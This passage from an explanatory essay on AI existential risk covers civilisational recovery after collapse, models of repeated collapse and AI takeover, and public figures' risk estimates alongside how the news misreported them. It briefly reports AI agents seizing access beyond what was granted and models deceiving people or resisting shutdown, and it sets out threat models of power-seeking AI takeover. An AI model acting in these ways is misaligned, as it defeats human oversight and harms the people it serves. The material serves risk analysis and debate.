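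MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95% if survivors have accessible coal and 90% if they do not. These are quick guesses, but he considers the difference large enough to be another reason to leave coal in the ground. Dartnell is more worried and has written that an industrial revolution without coal would be at least very difficult.

Survivors would also have to cooperate, often with strangers. People outside the tropics, for example, would need long-distance trade to get natural rubber for new tyres. Survivors might instead fight over leftover supplies until it was too late to plant crops. Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that fighting has sometimes died down because people lacked basic necessities, but that she knows of no case of the reverse. This is too reassuring, since wars have often caused famines by driving farmers off their land, as in South Sudan in 2017. Her stronger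 argument is that it would be very surprising if every group made the same mistake.

### How long rebuilding might take

About 10,000 years passed between the first farms and the first factories. Rodriguez takes this as her best guess for how long industrialisation would take if history ran again. She then estimates how much the remains of the old civilisation would change the pace:

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
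|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving books and knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these figures gives a recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, taking 100 to 3,700 years. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, an estimate Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that gain, recovery would take about 1,100 to 18,000 years. In her pessimistic case, in which the first industrial revolution was lucky, it would take 1,000 to 33,000 years.

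To turn these times into odds, Rodriguez asks whether a natural disaster would kill everyone first. The genus *Homo* has survived for so long that its yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving for 3,700 years is

*e*^(−3,700/870,000) ≈ 99.6%

and her overall odds of recovery are between 97% and 99.99%. The calculation assumes that people who survive for long enough always rebuild. If they lacked something essential, such as usable energy or a climate suited to farming, they might never industrialise however long they lived. The high percentages are therefore odds of avoiding natural extinction, and they say little about whether the survivors could escape stagnation.

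Jehn (2024) estimates recovery times from the historical record and gives less weight to what survivors would inherit. It estimates that going from foraging to established farming would take about 2,000 years, reaching a complex pre-industrial society about 2,500 more, and industrialising about another 500. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. China industrialised much faster, cutting the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years. But China could learn from countries that had already industrialised, which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not do.

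Books could replace some of that help, which is why Rodriguez expects a quicker recovery, but they could not replace the machines that China bought. Jehn and Rodriguez also disagree about whether survivors would industrialise again. Jehn thinks they would probably regain a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years but is unsure whether they would go further, because an industrial revolution has started only once. Rodriguez argues that the first one spread so quickly that nobody else had time to start another, and that some historians believe ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close.

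### What past collapses can show

Most historical crises did not end in collapse. In the data discussed in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, about half of the crises ended in some kind of civil war and only about 5% in some kind of collapse. They lasted from less than a year to more than 200 years, with a median of 22.

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher whose book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers more than 400 societies, defines collapse as a rapid and lasting loss of population, identity and social complexity. In an essay that Brewminate reposted, he writes that almost every past civilisation eventually collapsed, but that some, including the Chinese and Egyptian ones, recovered or changed form. He cites Easter Island as a permanent collapse, though a 2024 study of ancient DNA in *Nature* found no sign that its population had crashed before Europeans arrived.

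All of these collapses were regional. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half lasted almost a thousand more years and preserved many of the books that western Europe had lost. Ordinary people could often manage without their rulers. Kemp argues in Aeon's *The great myth of empire collapse* that poems from the time describe hunger and misery, but physical evidence suggests people were healthier than the poems imply.

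Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be mild, because most people in rich countries have never grown their own food and a failing state may have nuclear weapons. In *Are we on the road to civilisation collapse?*, he compares civilisation to a badly built ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb. A short fall does little harm, but a fall from high enough could be fatal. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, likewise argues that some kinds of complexity make societies fragile enough to pose an existential risk.

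Kemp's ladder is a good argument that modern societies could fall further than ancient ones, but a weaker argument that nobody could recover. In pre-industrial societies, 50 to 80% of workers farmed, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States today. But many of the world's subsistence farmers never came to depend much on modern technology and trade. A global failure of trade might ruin New York but leave parts of rural Ethiopia largely unchanged.

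Climate is another reason for caution. Farming began in several separate regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that it needs a mild and stable climate. Haydn Belfield and Simon Beard, both at Cambridge, suggested on the Future of Life Institute's *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat* podcast that researchers should reconsider climate change as an existential threat. If survivors inherited a much hotter and less stable climate, how quickly early farmers built civilisations would be a poor guide to the survivors' prospects.

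The Black Death is the best-known example of mass death without lasting collapse. It killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century. Kings kept collecting taxes, and England and France were at war again within a decade. Survivors had more land and higher wages, and some historians think expensive labour later encouraged people to invent machines. The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this, finding that the gains had disappeared within about a century.

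The Black Death killed farmers but left their fields and ploughs, so each survivor had more to live on. A global failure of supply chains would have almost the opposite effect, at first leaving eight billion people alive but cutting off the fuel, fertiliser and spare parts that farmers use to feed them. Most medieval villagers also ate what grew nearby and used tools that a local smith could mend. The Black Death is therefore good evidence that institutions can outlast the death of a third or more of the population, but it cannot show whether hungry city dwellers could restart an oil refinery whose parts come from a dozen countries.

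### Modelling repeated collapse

A civilisation that recovered could again make nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI, so it might collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* represents this as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The states are extinction, a struggle for survival, pre-industrial society, industrial society, a "time of perils" in which people can destroy their civilisation, settlements on several planets, and settlements around other stars. The model treats the last state as permanently safe.

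The post leaves the probabilities for its readers to choose. Suppose that a civilisation in the time of perils has a 50% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of collapse, and that survivors of a collapse have a 90% chance of returning to the time of perils. If *P* is the chance of ever reaching safety from the time of perils, then

*P* = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × *P*

which gives *P* ≈ 78%. Just after a collapse, the chance is 0.9 × 78%, or about 70%. In this example a collapse that people could survive would still cost humanity 8 percentage points of its chance of lasting safety.

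In another version of the model, each civilisation uses up the easiest resources, leaving less for the next. If the chance of rebuilding halves after every collapse, from 90% to 45% and so on, humanity's chance of reaching safety falls from 72% to 54% after the first collapse. This loss is more than twice as large as in the earlier version. Someone who believed this version might put more effort into saving coal and phosphorus for later civilisations than into helping the next one recover quickly. One reader of *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, which makes a similar argument about resources, points out that even a single collapse might block further progress if resources were scarce.

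Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, chose parameter values for a different model and ran it for ten imagined futures, each lasting 1,000 years. The modelled civilisation is either active or collapsed. While active, it uses up a fixed amount of its resources each year. It collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes, and the probability of a disaster is fixed each year. After a set delay, it starts again with a fraction of its original resources.

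In the future called Ouroboros, civilisation starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. Seventy years later it restarts with 35% of the original stock, or 280 units, which last 215 years. After another 70-year gap, it is active for the last 30 years of the 1,000-year period, for a total of 860 active years. If it restarted with 60% of the original stock, it would collapse only once. If it used resources half as fast, it would not collapse at all in that period. The size of the restart stock and the rate of resource use matter most in six of the seven futures prone to collapse, while random disasters matter most in the seventh.

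Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation. The results follow closely from those values. Their Golden Age society never collapses because they gave it no resource use and no disasters. Living with the Land, which they describe as a low-impact society, is active only 38% of the time, largely because they gave it the fastest resource use of the ten societies. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect because technology plays no part in the equations for resources or recovery, but Rodriguez expects surviving equipment and knowledge to help a great deal. Every collapse in the model ends on schedule, so the model cannot be used to estimate whether a civilisation would recover.

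### Recovery after four AI-driven shocks

A one-off attack, such as using AI to sabotage many power grids, does no new damage once the attackers stop or lose access. People can then make repairs while their food and fuel last. MacAskill points to Hiroshima, where some trains were running the day after the atomic bombing and the population returned to its earlier level within about a decade. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan. If an attack damaged every continent, there might be no intact region to send engineers, transformers or grain.

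A pandemic would leave machines intact but kill people who know how to run them. If it killed half of humanity, most occupations would still have plenty of experienced workers, and the Black Death would be a reasonable guide to recovery. If it killed 99.9% of people at random, a skill that only 1,000 specialists had would have a 37% chance of disappearing. The survivors would still inherit nearly all the metal, buildings and fuel. For that reason, *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that a nuclear war, which destroys resources, might do more long-term damage than a pandemic.

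An economic crash like the Great Depression leaves productive capacity in place, but even a temporary setback might matter. In a rough example from the same post, the yearly risk of a major catastrophe is 0.2%, so a depression that sets progress back by ten years makes humanity about 2% less likely to reach safety without such a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term chances by a fifth, the depression reduces them by about 0.4%.

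After an AI takeover, the systems that caused the disaster would still exist and could stop people from recovering. Suppose rebuilding takes 300 years and hostile AI systems have a 1% chance each year of finding the attempt and stopping it. The chance of rebuilding successfully would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the yearly chance of being stopped were 0.1%, the chance of success would be about 74%. If it were as low as the natural extinction rate Rodriguez used, the chance of success would be more than 99.9%. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, and it might change as the systems improved or wore out.

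Neither model covers permanent disempowerment, in which there might be nothing to rebuild. In the Markov chain, misaligned AI is equivalent to extinction, while in the model by Blanco and colleagues it is one of the random disasters after which civilisation always restarts.

Historical recoveries are weak evidence about recovery from an AI takeover, because survivors of disasters such as plagues and droughts usually had no opponent trying to stop them from rebuilding. Conquered peoples are a closer comparison. Many colonies in Asia and Africa won independence after 1945, partly because war had weakened empires that relied on local workers and soldiers. Indigenous peoples in North America and Australia, whom settlers mostly displaced rather than employed, have never regained most of their land. AI systems with their own factories and robots would need people even less than the settlers did.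 AI systems that could not maintain those factories would eventually break down, though, and any survivors would then face the ordinary difficulties of rebuilding.

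## What AI leaders say about the danger

Prominent people in AI disagree about how likely any of these catastrophes is, and they often use the same words for different events. In its one-sentence open letter of 2023, the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the letter, as did Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not.

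The statement gave no probability, date or policy, which helps to explain why so many people agreed to it. People who put the chance of extinction this century at 1% could sign it alongside people who expected extinction within ten years. It also included no call to stop building AI. Several signatories have since given numerical estimates, but these are of little use unless readers know what event and period they cover and what conditions they assume.

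### Researchers who think the risk is high

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, and in September 2025 he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Problem*, an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They are much less sure about the date. In 2025 they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away. They also believe that governments could prevent the catastrophe by acting forcefully enough.

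In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, so he knows the same evidence as many people who give far lower figures.

Hinton's estimates have varied. Bensinger and colleagues quote him calling a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. He explained at the time that he usually gives a lower figure because many people he knows are less worried. More recently, according to Antena 3, he said that 10% within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that people could still avoid these dangers if companies and governments stopped denying them, Infobae reports, when he introduced Christiano's second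 lecture in Toronto.

Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic, because he thought his non-profit, LawZero, had found a promising way to build AI with no goals of its own.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as adding that the company was "trying its best". The figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He worries instead about superintelligence, which he says nobody yet has a plan to align.

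The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) wrongly gives Hubinger's period as "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of the ten stated in the article. The mistake may come from a statement by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week. Coxon claimed, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

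### Christiano's estimates, and how news reports changed them

Between September and November 2026, Christiano gave several estimates that are easy to confuse:

| Where | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | All things considered | 4% |
| Statement, 9 September | The same | 3 years | All things considered | 15% |
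| Lecture, 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | All things considered | "High risk", no number |
| Lecture, 9 November | AI takeover | None attached | Fastest and easiest development | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | None attached | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |
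| Podcast, 16 November | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | Nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 |

The 15% and the coin flip are consistent, because the 15% is an overall estimate and the coin flip assumes that companies develop AI as fast as they can. In Toronto, Christiano said he hoped the probability was much lower than a coin flip, because companies would not develop AI that fast. He said in September that his figures expressed a subjective belief and did not come from a model.

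News reports often left out that condition. Head Topics' *Paul Christiano Warns of High AI Accident Risk* reports a coin-flip chance of takeover within three years without the assumption about speed. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* keeps the assumption but applies the coin-flip odds to the three-year period, which Christiano had not done. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, begins by calling a coin toss perhaps the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", though the quotation further down includes the condition. Infobae reported the condition correctly.

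Constantin (2026) quotes Christiano's podcast remark accurately, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns a comparison into an estimate. If he was thinking in ratios, even his September figure of 4% would be more like 10% than 1%, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He had probably grown more concerned, because he had become more confident that AI progress would accelerate, but the remark doesn't show that his estimate had more than doubled.

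Christiano gave no probability of mass death in any of these statements. In September he wrote that if developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could" then die. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* mentions the possible deaths in its headline and explains the conditions in the text.

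He had separated these outcomes in a 2023 post. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%, so he expected about half of all takeovers to leave most people alive. He gave another 9% to most humans dying from other causes, such as war, around the time powerful AI arrived. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He warned readers that his numbers changed from day to day and should be treated as having "0.5 significant figures".

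His most quoted sentence from Toronto was that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He was referring to the rest of their lives. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so if *p* is someone's chance of dying in an AI accident, their chance of dying of cancer is roughly 0.25 × (1 − *p*). For the AI accident to be more likely, *p* has to be more than 20%. This fits his other figures if much of the danger comes after the next three years. Wilkins changed the period again by writing that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months".

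Wilkins also quotes Christiano as giving a 20% chance that within a year AI would prevent people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or had suffered collateral damage. Webtekno attributes that estimate to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. Webtekno is probably right, because in the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, the sentence that Wilkins places straight after the 20% figure follows a different remark. The estimate also covers more than takeover. It includes released biological weapons and major wars, and a major war could ruin normal life for years while leaving people in charge of their future.

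Alex Turner's estimate changed in a similar way when it was reported. Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, spoke at the NDTV World Summit in October. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* includes his qualification, "It depends on what we do next", in the text but not in the headline. NDTV Profit, reporting the same talk, describes the event as human extinction *or* a catastrophic derailment of civilisation. That is much broader than extinction alone, and a derailed civilisation might recover. Turner called the figure intuitive and said he thought trustworthy AI was a solvable scientific problem.

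Two months earlier, Turner had given a figure of 25%, reported in Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. "P(doom)" is a popular shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but people define it differently, so the change from 25% to one in three could mean that Turner had grown more worried or that he was answering a different question. In 2021 he would have said 80% or 85%, if somebody developed AGI.

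### Company heads who warn while they build

Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He did not define the phrase, so it could cover anything from a terrible decade to extinction. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the dangers at length but wrote that stopping AI development or slowing it substantially was untenable, because others would continue.

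By September he was asking for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that AI is starting to improve itself across the industry, and proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The other two need rivals and governments to agree, so Anthropic remained free to continue at its existing speed until they did.

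An open letter of July 2026 had already used the title "Pacing the Frontier", and people now use the phrase for quite different proposals. Turner wants governments to license the largest training runs and slow them down, while smaller companies carry on. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months. He told Patel that otherwise a company that slowed down for safety could lose its models to a thief who would not slow down. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano admits that few people share his view on pausing.

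Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is far more optimistic, but it still puts solving alignment before making superintelligence widely available. After Amodei's essay appeared, the news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to let in outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied "Dario is right".

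Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that he saw about an 80% chance of a good outcome and a 20% chance of annihilation. These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a disaster that most people survive or for permanent disempowerment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refuses to give a number because that would imply precision nobody has. He told the interviewer Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible. At Davos in January 2026, he indicated he would support a pause if every company and country joined.

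The usual defence of building something so dangerous is that others will build it anyway, so careful people should be among the leaders. This may be sound for each company separately, but if they all reason this way, nobody slows down. Coxon believes this has happened. Joint commitments would solve the problem if outsiders could check them, so the offer of evaluators matters more than expressions of agreement.

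### Those who doubt extinction or see no need to slow down

Gates warned of a billion deaths and fears mass death more than extinction, but Scribner reports that Gates could see a future in which AI wipes out humanity. In his August essay, Gates saw a "very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He was describing AI's overall effect on society, including injustice, not estimating deaths.

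LeCun said in 2019 that fears of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown would be relevant only in "a fantasy world". Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* lists later experiments in which models did such things, and the attack on Hugging Face makes his dismissal even harder to defend. He could still be right that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as he told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026. He has left Meta to build a different kind of AI. If he is right, the leading companies are further from superintelligence than they think, though agents that fall well short of it can still cause serious damage.

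LeCun and Hinton disagree publicly about the danger, but both think that people's safety would depend on a powerful system's basic drives. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun replied that he had long wanted to build in empathy and submission to humans. He is much more confident than Hinton that engineers can choose a system's drives.

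Marcus sees no credible route to extinction in the near term, but he has campaigned for AI regulation for years, and in 2025 he wrote that his estimate of the danger, though still low, had risen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt inventions and rightly keep them out of dangerous work until they prove reliable. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very clever system can still be unable to do much if people limit its access and check its actions.

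Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine that would destroy the world to complete a trivial task would fail at ordinary jobs first, so nobody would give it power. This is a good argument when people decide how much access a system gets, but a weaker one when the system can take access for itself, as OpenAI's agents did a year after their essay appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that one company's poor security is a reason for better security. They recommend spending on resilience because it helps whether or not their forecast is right.

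Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety problems, but he described it mainly as a tool for individuals. When other company heads backed a slower pace in September 2026, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. That decision shows that one company can hold back by itself, at least for a while, but not that every competitor would do so when a delay was expensive.

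Some people who doubt that AI will cause extinction still support slowing it down. Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher who is joining Harvard, is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence and suspects that useful intelligence may have a fairly low ceiling. But he told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he would support a pause because he fears a few companies gaining enormous power over an enfeebled public. He also wants less research on aligning superintelligence, because he thinks success would give those companies a superintelligence that obeys them.

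### Whether the warnings serve the companies

A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises the product's power, which may attract investors. The company may also benefit from strict rules if smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. LeCun raised this concern about rules in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a large espionage campaign. He told an American senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies, were manipulating the senator, and that their real target was open-weight models.

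The suspicion extends beyond companies. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety groups raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Shapira's post about Turner, for example, includes an appeal for donations. Wilkins finds Christiano's position inconsistent, arguing that someone who believed OpenAI's products might kill everyone should be trying to stop the company rather than sitting on its board.

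Christiano says that he joined the board because he might reduce the risk, and that his appointment endorses nothing. He has asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify. One of his critics in the safety field, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, commented on his statement that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field, and that joining the board amounted to a commitment not to discuss those companies honestly. This critic thinks that being close to a company makes researchers say too little about the danger, whereas LeCun thinks that companies say too much about it.

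Turner also thinks money can encourage companies to stay silent. He compared AI companies with the tobacco and oil industries, adding that "now part of big AI says these risks are fake". A company has commercial reasons to want customers to feel safe and regulators to stay away, so warning of danger is not always in its interest. Coxon likewise accused OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying how powerful their systems would become.

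The best reply to the charge of hype is that much the same warnings come from people who have little to gain and would not benefit from rules designed to protect OpenAI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Bengio runs a non-profit, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the industry's main project. Coxon gave up his job, and NDTV reported that he left before his Anthropic shares vested.

But agreement among so many people is weaker evidence here than it appears. Many of them have read the same books, worked together and tested their arguments on one another. Turner spent years on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, before rejecting several of Yudkowsky's claims. Employees who resign in alarm also get more attention than unworried employees who stay. Turner's resignation is a poor example of alarm about extinction, because he left over a contract between Google and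 the Pentagon.

Knowing people's motives helps us decide whose claims to check, but not whether those claims are true. A company's interest matters a great deal when it describes the danger of a model that only it can examine, because listeners have to trust it. Christiano argues from METR's published account of the Hugging Face attack, so anyone can examine his reasoning, whatever board he sits on.

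### What the camps disagree about

The widest disagreement is about speed. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. They are partly talking about different things, since Christiano means how fast AI improves inside a few companies and Narayanan and Kapoor mean how fast society adopts it. A takeover that started in a data centre would not depend on hospitals and law firms adopting the technology first. If superintelligence has not appeared by the end of 2027, that will be some evidence against Christiano's view but will not refute it, because he thought it probably would not appear within a year even if nobody slowed down.

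Even people in the same camp disagree about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work. He argues that models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and that developers can learn from many small failures because no single new model will be far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky fears developers will not have time to learn this way. The argument about small failures depends on gradual progress, so someone who expects an intelligence explosion has little reason to accept it.

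Both men changed their minds before the attack on Hugging Face. Turner said after the attack that technical alignment had gone "super awesome", but he still put the risk at 25% because he thinks companies are building AI too quickly. Good results with today's models therefore don't rule out serious concern about how people will use the next ones.

Gates, Marcus and Korman all doubt that AI could wipe out humanity, and they disagree with Christiano about its physical power. More evidence about robots and automated factories would help settle that disagreement, but better AI scores in mathematics would be barely relevant.

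Opinions differ on whether institutions would respond in time. Korman, who has written that the focus on extinction "is going to get people killed", expects failures to give people time to act. *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that people should see warning signs before any sudden takeover. Christiano doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. The attack on Hugging Face lends some support to both views, since OpenAI regained control but was slow to recognise its own agents.

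## Where the probability estimates come from

Most people who put a probability on an AI catastrophe do not explain how they reached it. For example, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Researchers who want a number that others can examine have tried three methods: multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, multiplying the chances that each barrier against disaster fails, and taking the median of many experts' estimates.

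### Multiplying the steps to disaster

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three abilities. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He breaks the argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

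| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the dangerous ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
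| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives the third premise only 40% partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. He also expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before a trillion-dollar one. The Hugging Face attack was such a warning, so the fourth premise now depends partly on how well developers and governments respond to it. The fifth premise requires a much larger failure than the fourth, because a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas and societies recover from hurricanes.

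Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. Otherwise the calculation counts the same doubt several times. Someone who doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070 must also doubt that the systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by then, but the first row already includes that doubt. Multiplying the six running products together, as if they were separate conditions, would give about 0.003%, nearly 2,000 times too low.

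In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not revise the six figures. Greater confidence that people would build powerful agents cannot explain the whole increase, because even if the first two premises were certain, the other four would give only 9.9%. He must have become more pessimistic about a later step, or about disasters that do not fit the six premises. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so the first two premises look stronger than in 2021. The argument therefore depends more on whether developers can make such agents safe and whether people can contain the failures.

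Carlsmith calls his figures unstable. The product is about 1% with low values for each premise and about 40% with high ones. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the result, because people are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also considers his figure a lower bound, because AI systems might take power even if one of the premises were false.

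### Multiplying the chances that barriers fail

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research needed to build such AI. In the alignment story, powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity. Disaster happens only if all four fail. The paper defines disaster as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

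They illustrate the method with imaginary people who hold different views. None of these figures is a measurement:

| Illustrative view | Technical plateau fails | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Humanity does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 22% |
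| Believer in a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each barrier, and therefore by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of disaster. (The paper mistakenly applies this factor to the chance of survival, but 99.99% is only about three times 34%.) Moderate disagreements about each barrier can produce an enormous disagreement about the overall risk, even among people who accept the same argument.

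Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. Someone who sees an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save humanity is left with a 20% chance of powerful AI, so they must be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the total risk below 5%. This is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it depends on the list of barriers being complete. A fifth barrier with a 50% chance of holding would cut the moderate optimist's 6% to 3%. Overlooking a route to survival therefore makes this method's estimate too high, whereas Carlsmith's is too low if it misses a route to disaster. Carlsmith's estimate also stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and a ban or a scientific obstacle is much less likely to last that long.

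Here too, each probability must be the chance that a barrier fails given that the earlier ones already have. Suppose that competition between AI developers is equally likely to be fierce or mild. Fierce competition brings more money for research, makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves less time for safety work, so each barrier has a 90% chance of failing. If competition is mild, each has a 10% chance of failing. Each barrier's overall chance of failing is then 50%, and multiplying the four chances together gives about 6%. But the true chance that all four fail is the average of 66% and 0.01%, or about 33%. Once one barrier has failed, competition is probably fierce, so the chance that the next one fails is 82%, not 50%.

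Success at one barrier can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should allow accidents, since preventing an accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But anyone who estimates the four probabilities separately will miss these effects.

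### Asking AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part, about 15% of those invited. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each participant received one of three questions at random. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added the time limit "within the next 100 years", and the third asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI.

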